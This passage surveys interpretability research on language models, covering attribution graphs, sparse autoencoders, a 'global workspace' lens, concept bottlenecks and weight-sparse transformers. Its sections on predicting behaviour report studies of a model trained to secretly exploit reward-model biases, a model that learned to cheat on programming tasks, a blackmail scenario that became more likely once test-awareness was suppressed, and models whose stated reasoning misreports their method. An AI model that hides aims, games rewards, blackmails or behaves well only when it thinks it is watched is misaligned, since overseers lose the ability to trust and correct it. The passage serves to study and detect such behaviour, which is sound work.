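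Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the loss in a smaller language model with 18 layers. They replaced its hidden units with transcoder features and left out the error terms. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

Adding the error terms makes the replacement's outputs match the original model's exactly, but only because those terms contain whatever the features missed. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and a replacement with the right outputs may still use different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues also simplified the graph, typically by removing about nine tenths of its nodes. This reduced the behaviour explained by 20%, and the graph often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

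Because the method fixes attention, it also can't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small", they found that the "antonym" features affected the answer mainly by changing where attention heads attended, which the graph doesn't show. They could still confirm what these features do without tracing how. When they replaced the features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in English, French or Chinese, depending on the language of the question.

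According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, researchers from five organisations have since worked together to replicate and extend attribution graphs. Their work matters because outsiders can't inspect the weights of Claude models.

### Whether the features are useful

If features correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at recognising harmful requests to a language model.

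The simpler method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. It uses every activation but doesn't show what any of them mean. Smith and colleagues compared it with probes that used only one or a few autoencoder features from Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which included new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look harmful.

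They expected the features to do better on the new prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs is less able to rely on accidental patterns. Instead, the ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A single feature couldn't separate even the training examples. About 20 features could, and they also worked on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

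In another comparison, Smith and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe also did worse than one fitted to the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. They suggested that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the probe combines many concepts. One could also object that the experiment tests whether a few understandable concepts are enough to classify these prompts, not whether the features are real.

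Their features did help them notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they corrected this before comparing the methods. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect accidental patterns and poor data similarly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more basic problem, which is that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in a test on artificial data where the researchers knew those features.

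Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but still considered them useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. The journal citations are a good example, since nobody would have trained a probe for a feature they did not suspect. For a property that people can already name and label, such as harmful intent, a linear probe currently seems better.

### A workspace inside the model

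A graph for one prompt doesn't describe how the whole model is organised. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) proposed a more general account based on global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to the theory, specialised processes run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it and the person can report it.

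Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They began with a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in activation space for each token in the model's vocabulary. It uses the matrix

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the list of activations at some layer and position, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The matrix records how much each number in h_final changes when a number in h changes slightly, averaged over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying Jh by the model's output weights gives every token a score, apart from a scaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that these activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

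The averaging is meant to exclude effects that depend on one context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the final score for "orange" by 1 in a text about fruit and lowers it by 1 in a text about paint. The average is 0, so the lens does not associate this direction with "orange". It would if the push raised the score in both texts.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions in reasoning that it doesn't write down. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left the rest unchanged. For example, if the two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) become (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

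Across 50 questions of this type, the exchange produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5. To check that the "spider" direction didn't simply contain the answer 8, the researchers also exchanged the answers. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers did, as expected if the model used the animal to work out the number of legs.

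The lens directions also affected the model's answers more than their share of the variation would suggest. The researchers obtained a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions at later layers.

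Gurnee and colleagues also tested tasks that don't seem to use the workspace. In one experiment, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it processed a question about the passage.

| Task | Normal response | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
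| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Text in Spanish | Text in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. The model must use information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it apparently doesn't get that information from the word "Spanish" in the workspace.

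Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on the controlled set of multi-step questions to near zero, but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. So the workspace may explain little of how the model passes such exams, even though passing them is one reason to say it has a college education.

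The workspace is a kind of functional abstraction whose variables are a small number of words that other parts of the model read. But the account doesn't describe most of the operations on those variables. It identifies where the model holds "France" when someone asks for the capital, but doesn't explain how the model gets from France to Paris. When the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of question, the predicted answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the workspace before the exchange.

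The lens directions also account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss concepts in the workspace that take several tokens to write.

Whether "global workspace" is the right name matters less for explaining the model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no obviously separate processors, and that information passes through its layers once instead of circulating as it does in the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), by two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, is one of several commentaries that Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as invited. Dehaene and Naccache write that they exchanged several rounds of questions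 with one of the researchers and that the study changed partly in response. The *J-Space* tutorial reproduces a small example of the lens on an openly available model, but most of the evidence still comes from one company's study of its own models.

The workspace account led to a surprising prediction. If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 tasks, stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each, and asked it to reflect. The only thing they trained it to do was give reflections based on a set of ethical principles.

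They report that the model then behaved measurably better on uninterrupted tasks, although they hadn't trained it directly on that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the workspace during these tasks, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. Because the same weights produce all of a network's answers, almost any training on ethical text might have affected its behaviour. The reversal is therefore better evidence than the improvement alone that the change depended on the workspace.

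### Predicting behaviour from the assistant's character

Post-training gives the model a character, the assistant, and knowing what the model associates with this character might help predict its behaviour in new situations. Gurnee and colleagues found that post-training changed the workspace even while the model was reading the user's message. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and said the pain was gone, the lens detected "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model before the end of the message. At the same point in the base model, it detected words like "pain" and "feels". The two models gave similar answers in these experiments, so the difference would have been hard to detect from their answers.

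Researchers have also studied models that they deliberately gave bad traits. They trained one model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to exploit these biases while hiding that aim. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues expected the features for the biases to activate only when a bias was relevant, but the features were active in every conversation between a human and the assistant.

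Suppressing the bias features changed this answer to "vegetables", although the graph showed that most of the support for "chocolate" came from other features that were active in recipes generally. Post-training had apparently taught the model a simple habit as well as a general aim.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens to a model with the same hidden aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the workspace on ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a comparison model without the aim. An investigator unaware of the aim could have used these words as a clue, but would still have found it hard to predict chocolate soup from them.

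In a second example, researchers trained a model on invented documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it for success on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat on many of these tasks and also developed other bad behaviour that nobody had trained directly. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained in longer programming tasks.

On 40 ordinary programming requests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of this model's responses, and essentially none in a comparison model. They found no such signal on other kinds of request, which is consistent with the bad behaviour being largely confined to programming. The words were already present after the training on documents, before the model had received any rewards for cheating, so they might have served as an early warning. But the researchers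 chose the list of words knowing that the model was dishonest, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same words would cause a false alarm.

They also made a prediction about a model that nobody had trained to misbehave. In a fictional test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The lens detected "fake" and "fictional" in the workspace, so the model might have behaved well partly because it represented the situation as a test.

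The researchers removed the directions for these and related words. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail 13 times in 180 runs, up from 0. It still declined in the great majority of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Even so, a safety test in which the model behaves well in every run may overstate how well it would behave in a situation it didn't represent as fictional.

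### Predicting mistakes from the training task

People can also predict a model's behavior from what they know about pretraining, without examining its activations. For example, Ku and colleagues reported that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time for lists of 30 letters but only 17% of the time for lists of 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 30 starts out ten times as likely as 29 to be the model's answer, and processing the list triples the odds of the right number. If the list has 30 letters, the odds in favour of 30 become 30 to 1, so the model is right about 97% of the time. If it has 29, the odds are still 10 to 3 in favour of 30, so the model is right only about 23% of the time. This is much the same pattern as in the experiment, and it doesn't require two different ways of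 counting.

This kind of explanation takes little effort to produce and applies to many tasks. It predicts that a model will make more mistakes when the right answer is unusual text, even if the task is no harder for a person. However, a newer model that writes out the count before answering might show a much smaller difference. The explanation also doesn't identify what happens inside the model when it counts.

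A language model can learn to look beyond the next token, though it is easy to assume otherwise because pretraining scores the model one token at a time. In a rhyming couplet, for example, the poet usually chooses the words of a line to lead up to its rhyme, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better. In hindsight, this is a reason to expect training to produce planning, but Lindsey and colleagues had to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out that it had learned to plan.

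### Asking the model

Dyer's graduate could presumably explain its own reasoning, and so can a language model. After Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

In the attribution graph, however, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another group used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Later features combined the two results to get 95. The graph for the longer prompt, in which the question about method followed the sum, contained the same features.

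Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation of addition differs from its method because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many explanations in its training text. Training separately adjusted the weights that produce sums, and nothing required the explanation to match the method. If they are right, a model's explanation should resemble what a person would write about the same task, whether or not the model does the task that way.

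The same problem can affect reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model worked backwards from a target answer, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it, although its written reasoning would have looked like an ordinary calculation to a reader.

But written reasoning is sometimes part of how the model reaches an answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. The written steps presumably held intermediate results that the workspace could no longer hold. Even in such cases, the model may leave out something that influenced the calculation.

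Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model can report what is in its workspace. They told it that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. In some runs, they added the lens direction for a word, such as "lightning", while the model processed this message. It named the added word in most of these runs and didn't produce the word elsewhere in its answer.

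They then switched off the 1% of attention heads that seemed to specialise in passing workspace content between positions. Correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce them. The reports therefore depended on the activations they described, unlike the explanation of addition. However, the researchers had added a single word to a part of the model they had already linked to speech, and naming a word is much easier than describing a procedure.

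The model's output also doesn't always reflect a signal in its workspace. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the workspace, as if the model were about to object. In 88% of cases it still argued for that option, with no sign of a conflict in the text.

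Asking the model a question can even change what its workspace contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage with lines of similar length and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have used some measure of line length, but the lens showed no numbers in the workspace. Exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on where the lines ended. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared in the workspace while the model read the same passage, and it answered "46". The same exchange now changed its answer to "65". The model could report the length when asked, but it had not used the number in its workspace to decide where to break the lines.

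## Building the structure in before or during training, 1988 to 2026

Dyer's remedy was to analyse the task first and use that analysis to design the network. He and Risto Miikkulainen, a colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried this on restaurant stories similar to the one in Dyer's commentary.

### Modular networks that read stories

Miikkulainen and Dyer (1991), in *Natural Language Processing with Modular Neural Networks and Distributed Lexicon*, described small networks that communicate through a shared lexicon, which holds a list of numbers for each word. Miikkulainen developed this into DISCERN, a system that reads short stories, remembers them, paraphrases them and answers questions about them. Backpropagation trained six of its modules:

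| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence parser | Words, one at a time | Who did what to whom in the sentence |
| Story parser | Parsed sentences | The type of story, and who or what fills each role |
| Story generator | A story's roles | A sequence of parsed sentences |
| Sentence generator | A parsed sentence | Words |
| Cue former | A parsed question | A partial story, used to search memory |
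| Answer producer | The question and the story from memory | A parsed answer |

The lexicon and the story memory were self-organising maps, which are grids of units that learn to respond to similar inputs at neighbouring positions.

Each role had its own group of output units, so the pattern for "John" in the patron's group meant that John was the patron. This handled the role binding that Dyer thought simple networks could not do. Miikkulainen (1990) similarly divided the work of parsing relative clauses between networks. In "the girl who liked the dog saw the boy", a lower network can parse "who liked the dog" without identifying who liked it, and a higher network then fills in the girl.

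Nobody chose the numbers that stood for each word. Backpropagation usually stops at the weights from the input units, but Miikkulainen and Dyer carried the error one step further back and changed the word's code r as well:

Δr = −ε ∂E/∂r

For example, if the code for "waiter" is (0.6, 0.3), the derivatives are −0.04 and 0.02, and ε is 0.5, the code becomes (0.62, 0.29), and every module then uses the new code. Words with similar uses get similar corrections, so their codes become alike. This would be a problem for names, because the system has to distinguish John from Bill. The researchers therefore made several copies of one learned code and added a few fixed numbers to identify each copy. This also let the system handle a new person without learning a new code.

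The shared lexicon avoided the problem of private codes that Dyer had raised, since all the modules learned the same codes together. An investigator could also read what one module passed to the next by looking up the nearest word for each role, and so find out which module had made a mistake. But each module still contained ordinary hidden units whose functions nobody had set, so the design explained the system only down to the level of its modules.

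Bookman (1994), reviewing Miikkulainen's book on DISCERN, observed that very few connectionists had tried to build comprehensive models of language understanding. But the original system handled only three kinds of story, each in three versions, and each story could follow only one script. To add hospital visits, someone would have had to work out their roles and write training stories for them.

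### Why general architectures displaced these designs

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that this kind of work tends to lose in the long run to general methods based on search and learning. He wrote that building in researchers' own understanding of a task helps at first, but later limits the system because the design can't make good use of more computing power as it gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure they have already discovered.

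The history of language processing fits this pattern. Language models trained on ordinary text learned to resolve pronouns in restaurant stories without anyone defining a patron or a waiter, and the same training taught them to do so in stories about hospital visits.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful systems also depend on human design. For example, networks for image recognition usually apply the same weights at every position in the image, so they don't have to learn to recognize a cat separately in each position. People did design this structure, as Brooks says, but it applies to almost any object, whereas DISCERN's roles applied only to particular stories. Both essays are mainly about performance. If Sutton is right that designed networks perform worse, they may still be easier to explain, and we can ask how much performance we would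 have to give up for an explanation.

### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to obtain the explanation at little cost. They noted that end-to-end networks had overtaken earlier models of this type in accuracy, so they adapted a modern network instead of designing one from the beginning. They resized one layer to have one unit for each concept that experts use, then trained those units to predict the concepts. The prediction is

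ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the image x into concepts, such as "bone spurs", and f turns the concepts into an answer, such as the severity of arthritis. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training minimises both errors together:

L = (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts)

They used ten concepts to grade knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, and 112 concepts to identify 200 species of bird.

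| Training | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without concepts | 0.44 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.42 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.42 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.44 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on x-rays, but it raised the error on birds by two to seven percentage points. It also let people correct the network. Replacing just two predicted x-ray concepts with the true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When Koh and colleagues tested bird networks on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, the standard network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48%.

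But a concept unit can carry information that has little to do with its concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained x-ray networks with only one concept each. For the tenth concept, a model given the true value predicted the grade with an error of 0.80, so this concept alone is a poor predictor of the grade. The independent network's error was similar, at 0.79. The joint network's error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts, so its unit must have carried other information about the grade.

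Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

which means that the predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does. Suppose there are four equally common species of bird, and two have striped wings. The true concept narrows the choice from four species to two, which is one bit of information. If the concept unit outputs 0.02, 0.08, 0.91 and 0.97 for the four species, rounding gives the right concept every time, but the exact value identifies the species, which is two bits. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) likewise traces the problem to these graded values.

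One remedy is to round every prediction to 0 or 1 before f uses it, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes networks that do this. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage is weaker with binary concepts but still happens. For example, a network could consistently predict "no stripes" for one striped species, and f could use that mistake to recognise the species.

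A low leakage score doesn't show that a model's concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by leakage, meaning how much extra information about the answer their concepts carry. The original design scored 0.052, and two later ones scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its answers.

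Independent training seems the safest option, because f can't learn a private code. Even then, g may not detect the concept that its name suggests. To remove noise from the bird labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. As *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out, some photographs therefore have labels for parts of the bird that aren't visible. If the label says "yellow chest" and the bird is facing away, the network can get it right only by recognising the species, or something correlated with it, and inferring the chest colour from that, which reverses the intended order of the steps. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that evaluations still rely on these shared labels.

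Margeloiu and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. They used several methods to highlight the parts of a photograph that affected the prediction of each concept. For "wing pattern", the methods highlighted the whole bird after both joint and independent training. They cautioned that these methods may be unreliable.

Correcting a concept is a more direct check, because supplying the true values should help if f uses the concepts as intended. Koh and colleagues trained one joint x-ray network with very little weight on the concepts. Supplying the true values made its answers slightly worse, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the architecture alone.

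### Training on interchange interventions

A concept bottleneck specifies what one layer should represent but not how the rest of the network should use it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, trained networks to match a complete causal model of the task. Their method, interchange intervention training, applies the interchange test during training rather than afterward. Any mismatch between the network's output and the causal model's prediction counts as an error, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce it.

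Their smallest example is a network that computes AND, with two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This happens only when a and b are both 1, so it is right on all four inputs. The intended description is that h₁ holds a and h₂ holds b. We can test this by taking h₁ from a run on (1, 0), where it is 0.45, and putting it into a run on (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.5. According to the description, a and b are now both 1, so the output should be "true". But h₁ + h₂ is 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

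Six of the 32 possible swaps failed in this way because each unit relied on a small contribution from the other input. After a single training update on one of the failed swaps, all 32 gave the right result. The update increased the large weights and lowered the threshold, but left the two weights of 0.05 unchanged. The first unit's value therefore still depends slightly on b, though this no longer affects any answer. After the update, the description is correct about how each unit affects the output, but only approximately correct about what each unit contains.

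In a larger experiment, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. Some digits never appeared in certain positions during training. For example, the top-right digit was never a 1, 2 or 3. The test included these cases.

| Training | Correct, training grids | Correct, test grids | Swaps correct, training grids | Swaps correct, test grids |
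|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99% | 0% | 89% | 21% |
| Swaps within one position | 99% | 0% | 99% | 17% |
| Swaps between positions as well | 100% | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| Standard, with rearranged images | 99% | 91% | 99% | 92% |

The network in the second row matched the causal model on 99% of swaps between training grids but only 17% of swaps between test grids, so it had learned the intended structure only for familiar inputs. Swapping between positions helped a lot, presumably because it trained the later layers on cases with a 1 at the top right. Cutting up the training images and rearranging them worked almost as well.

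In another experiment, a language model called BERT judged whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another. After training with extra examples made by exchanging phrases, it answered perfectly but did very badly on the interchange tests. Interchange training made it almost perfect on both, as long as the researchers placed the variable in the middle layers or later. A network can thus pass even a difficult test of behaviour without having the structure its designers intended.

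The method worked less well when a network had to turn commands into movements around a grid. On commands that required movement in a new direction, the best version was right 15% of the time and passed 12% of the interchange tests.

Interchange training has an advantage over testing a finished network because the researchers choose where each variable belongs before training, so they can't later search for a complicated mapping that makes the description fit. Geiger and colleagues also proved that if the training error is zero for all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. However, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different mappings can give different results. Passing every swap also doesn't rule out other descriptions. The network that adds x, y and z in one step would satisfy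 training for "first add x and y" without changing.

A bigger limitation is that someone has to write the causal model. This is easy for AND and possible for a game with four digits, but nobody can write one for most of what a language model does.

### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can instead constrain the form of a network without specifying its algorithm. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each hidden unit then had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many units.

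They compared, on 20 simple tasks, sparse and ordinary models that predicted code equally well. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when the rest of the model was held at its average activations. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

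One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. One hidden unit is active for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

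Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing lists to predict a model's mistakes. The model has to output one bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and outputs two if the average exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. Among 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model should close only one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake, making the model output two brackets when only one is needed. The full model made both mistakes, and ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results are strong evidence for the description because the researchers worked out the mistakes from the circuit.

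These were favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each circuit. In harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several units. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that holding the rest of the network at its average is a fairly weak test. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs and swaps any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing.

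For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

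They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar change for the colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. The two models may still compute their answers differently, since training optimized the bridges to translate activations well and the sparse model to reproduce the ordinary model's outputs.

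*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. The ordinary models included the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage would hold in a model large enough to pass a university exam.
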